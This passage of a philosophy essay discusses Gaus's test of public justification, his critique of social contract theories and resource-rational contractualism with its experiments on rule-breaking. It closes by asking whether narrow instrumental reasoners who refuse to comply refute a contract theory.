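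In his test of public justification, Gaus counts only the endorsement of "Members of the Public", idealised versions of actual people who keep their own convictions but reason about them carefully. Gaus also requires their standards to be mutually intelligible, so that others can recognise them as reasons without sharing them. Betty, an atheist, can understand Alf's religious objection to fishing on Sundays. If he objected to a rule only because it contained thirteen words, his objection wouldn't count, because she couldn't understand it as a reason.

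A narrow instrumental reasoner could easily pass this requirement, since everyone understands the objection that a rule would lose him money. He still fails to qualify, because Gaus defined moral agency partly by contrast with Hobbes's instrumental reasoners and with psychopaths, as Vallier (2023) explains in *The Social Philosophy of Gerald Gaus*. Psychopaths can follow rules and cooperate, but they lack working moral emotions, so other people can't stand in "moral relations" with them. Vallier uses this term for relations in which people have good grounds to think each other fit targets of attitudes such as resentment and indignation.

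In a society made up only of narrow instrumental reasoners, nobody would be a Member of the Public. Gaus's test wouldn't apply to that society, so it wouldn't show that the society's rules were unjustified.

Mixed societies raise a more practical problem. Suppose a village has ninety moral agents and ten people who reason only instrumentally. A rule that gave the ten all the unpleasant work would be publicly justified if each of the ninety had sufficient reason to endorse it. Some of the ninety would probably object on behalf of the ten, who would have no standing to object for themselves. Vallier notes that one may wonder whether Gaus gives us grounds to treat outsiders by the same principles as members.

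It would also be hard to identify the ten. In Vallier's reconstruction, a belief about someone's moral agency needs good evidence but not all the evidence. A knave who hides his thefts gives his neighbours good evidence that he is a moral agent like them.

Gaus had an argument for why people should want to be moral agents. As Vallier reconstructs it, somebody who values love and friendship already values principles of trust and respect, because these relationships consist partly in following them. Once she sees other people as agents with reasons of their own, she will find it uncomfortable to follow these principles with her friends but ignore them with strangers. Giving up morality would mean giving up most of what she cares about. Yet plenty of people are loyal to their friends and dishonest with strangers, and seem comfortable with it. Even if the argument shows that they are inconsistent,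 it doesn't show that they will change.

Social-moral rules may not require public justification. In *What We May Demand of Each Other*, May (2013) rejects two of Gaus's arguments that they do. If rules can bind people who have no sufficient reason of their own to endorse them, then it matters less who belongs to the public.

### What every contract fixes in advance

Gaus's criticism of social contract theories bears directly on the role of internalisation. Each theory specifies at the start who is included, what they disagree about, how much they want to agree and what counts as having no agreement. He compares several theories in these terms, including those of John Locke, Rawls and the contemporary political philosopher Jonathan Quong.

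| | Who takes part | Why they want to agree | What they have without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Locke** | Sensible people who interpret natural law differently | Acting on private judgement leads to disorder | A state of nature |
| **Rawls** | People ready to propose fair terms and keep them | They have a strong moral interest in sharing fair rules | General egoism |
| **Quong** | People with liberal commitments | They want terms that fit those commitments | A non-liberal outcome |

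Gaus thinks these restrictions hide much of the disagreement that a contract is supposed to resolve. He breaks a moral outlook into six elements, including a person's values, how she categorises the world and what she predicts each option would lead to. If there are ten reasonable positions on each element, and people can combine them freely, there are a million reasonable outlooks, and 100,000 would remain even if everyone agreed completely about values.

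People who disagree widely about justice will probably also disagree about how important it is to share rules. Gaus says that a contract theory "avoids, rather than responds to" the challenge of moral diversity if it assumes that these people want agreement to roughly the same degree.

The criticism applies especially to narrow instrumental reasoners, whom Rawls leaves out of the contract. He is entitled to write a theory for people with a sense of justice, but he can't then use it to show that a society needs them.

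In a footnote, Gaus counts his own work among the contract theories that he thinks break down when diversity is great. In his eligible set and later computer models, the people themselves settle two of the four matters, namely how much they want agreement and what counts as having no agreement. But every agent in the models acts on some view of justice. His criticism therefore still applies to his own work on who is included, though not on the wish to agree.

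### Rules as cheap substitutes for bargaining

*Resource-rational contractualism*, a recent psychology paper by Levine, Chater and colleagues, uses the idea of a contract to explain how people make moral judgements. It proposes that the ideal way to settle a conflict of interests would be for everyone affected to negotiate. This is usually impractical, so people save effort by imagining the negotiation or by agreeing on a rule that covers many cases. A household might agree that whoever cooks doesn't wash up, so that it doesn't have to settle the question every evening. The rule will sometimes give a result that nobody would have agreed to, such as making someone with a broken wrist wash up, and then they have reason to make an exception.

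Levine and colleagues distinguish this ideal from producing the greatest total benefit. In their example, two people divide ten tokens that are worth $1 each to one person and $2 each to the other. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first would not agree to it. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains, gives them five tokens each, worth $5 to the first person and $10 to the second.

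These bargainers need not care about fairness, which some commentators think is a mistake. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, argue that the theory conflates contractarianism with contractualism, and that explaining moral judgements about unequal parties requires principles of fairness that go beyond strategic self-interest. Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked participants about two bargaining outcomes that are rational in Nash's sense. More than 80% considered one immoral, and a plurality said the same of the other. Levine and colleagues had themselves raised the case of a worker who accepts terrible pay and conditions because she has no better option. Many people think this deal is wrong even though both sides gain from it.

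The theory does better at explaining when people think somebody may break a rule. In the first of several experiments by Levine and colleagues, a wealthy stranger offers a man called Hank between $100 and $1 million to do something to his neighbour's property, such as painting the house blue or breaking all the windows. Participants were more likely to approve when the offer was large and the damage small, as we would expect if they were asking whether the neighbour could be compensated. Even so, 59.7% of participants disapproved of every case they judged.

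A follow-up study tested whether the approving participants were thinking only about the total benefit. This time Hank would paint the house of a stranger, Steve, whom he couldn't contact. He had also read about Carol, whose house somebody had repainted by accident.

| Most morally acceptable choice for Hank | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Take the money and give some to Steve only | 42.3% |
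| Refuse the offer | 41.7% |
| Take the money and keep it all | 3.7% |
| Take the money and give it to charity | 1.8% |
| Take the money and give some to Carol only | 0% |

Participants seem to have thought that Hank needed Steve's agreement in particular, or the closest thing to it. If they had wanted to do the most good, more of them should have chosen charity, and if they had only felt sorry for people with unwanted paint, they should have favoured Carol as much as Steve. In a further study, participants favoured sharing the money more often when told that the neighbour was reasonable and would probably agree than when told that he would refuse.

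The people who refused may have treated the property rule as fixed or assumed that the owner would be furious. Unlike Hume's knave, many participants who approved would allow a breach only on terms they thought the victim would accept. Internalising a rule can therefore include some understanding of when to set it aside.

But participants were judging Hank's choices and did not have a million dollars of their own at stake. A narrow instrumental reasoner could predict exactly what Steve would accept, then paint the house and keep the money. Levine and colleagues assume that neither party can back out of an agreement once they make it, and leave unenforceable agreements to future research. Kuhlmeier and Dunfield, in *The third axis*, object that the theory "starts too late in the process", because an effective contract also requires people to find reliable partners.

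### When imagined agreements differ

People who imagine a negotiation may each imagine a different outcome. Levine and colleagues use the COVID-19 pandemic to illustrate how people renegotiate rules. Broad early rules such as "wear a mask at all times" gradually acquired exceptions for people outdoors or for a sip of water on a plane. Fu and Mei, in *Moral flexibility without mutual benefits*, draw the opposite lesson from the pandemic, arguing that moral change led to lasting disagreement. They say that people's social identities, emotional responses and tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe systematically prevented them from converging.

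Research on negotiation gives a further reason to expect this. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, report that negotiators overestimate how fair their own positions are and how far others will agree with them, and that negotiating doesn't always correct the misunderstanding. Suppose a trader delivers late and takes 5 off the price, believing that her customer would have accepted this, when he would have wanted 15 off. She thinks she has made a reasonable exception, he thinks she has broken her word, and neither is being dishonest. If people make many such exceptions, the shared rule can gradually break down even though they all care about what others would accept.

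People may be reasoning about agreements even if they persistently disagree, but the disagreement counts against the idea that such reasoning reliably leads them to the same rule. In *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues say that commentaries on the theory help to clarify its limits, and they revise the theory in response.

### Whether refusal to comply refutes a theory

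Suppose a critic proves that narrow instrumental reasoners would not keep the terms of some contract. To conclude that the theory behind the contract is false, the critic must also assume either that the theory implies such reasoners would keep those terms or that a rule can't be justified to people who won't keep it.

Moehler's theory implies that at least prudent agents will comply, so a farmer who profits from a secret pipe is a counterexample to it. Levine and colleagues set out to explain moral judgements, not compliance. The people who judged a rational bargain immoral are therefore evidence against their theory, but a man who judges correctly and then cheats is not.

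The premise that a rule can't be justified to people who won't keep it is more contentious. One defence is that nobody can have a duty to do what she is unable to do. But the narrow instrumental reasoner is able to send the goods, since she has them in her shop and knows the address. The critic would have to say that being unable to care about a rule is a way of being unable to follow it, which would also excuse many thieves. At the other extreme, the philosopher David Estlund, whom Gaus cites, accepts that a political theory might have no practical value at all. On that view, general disobedience to a rule is no evidence about whether the rule is just.

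Rawls is harder to classify because he offers stability as part of the case for his principles. He was writing about people with a sense of justice, so a critic cannot refute him just by proving that narrow instrumental reasoners would break those principles. The critic must also show that real societies contain too few people with a sense of justice, or that their sense of justice is too weak.

A society can fail in this way even if most of its members have a sense of justice. Take a town where 30% of traders are narrow instrumental reasoners, 30% give the rule a weight of 2.25 and 40% give it a weight of 3. At most 70% will be honest, but the traders with a weight of 2.25 need more than 80%, so they start to cheat. That leaves only 40% honest, which is too few for the traders with a weight of 3, and soon everybody cheats. If only 15% of the traders had been narrow instrumental reasoners,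 the other 85% could have stayed honest, provided they started out honest and expected each other to be.
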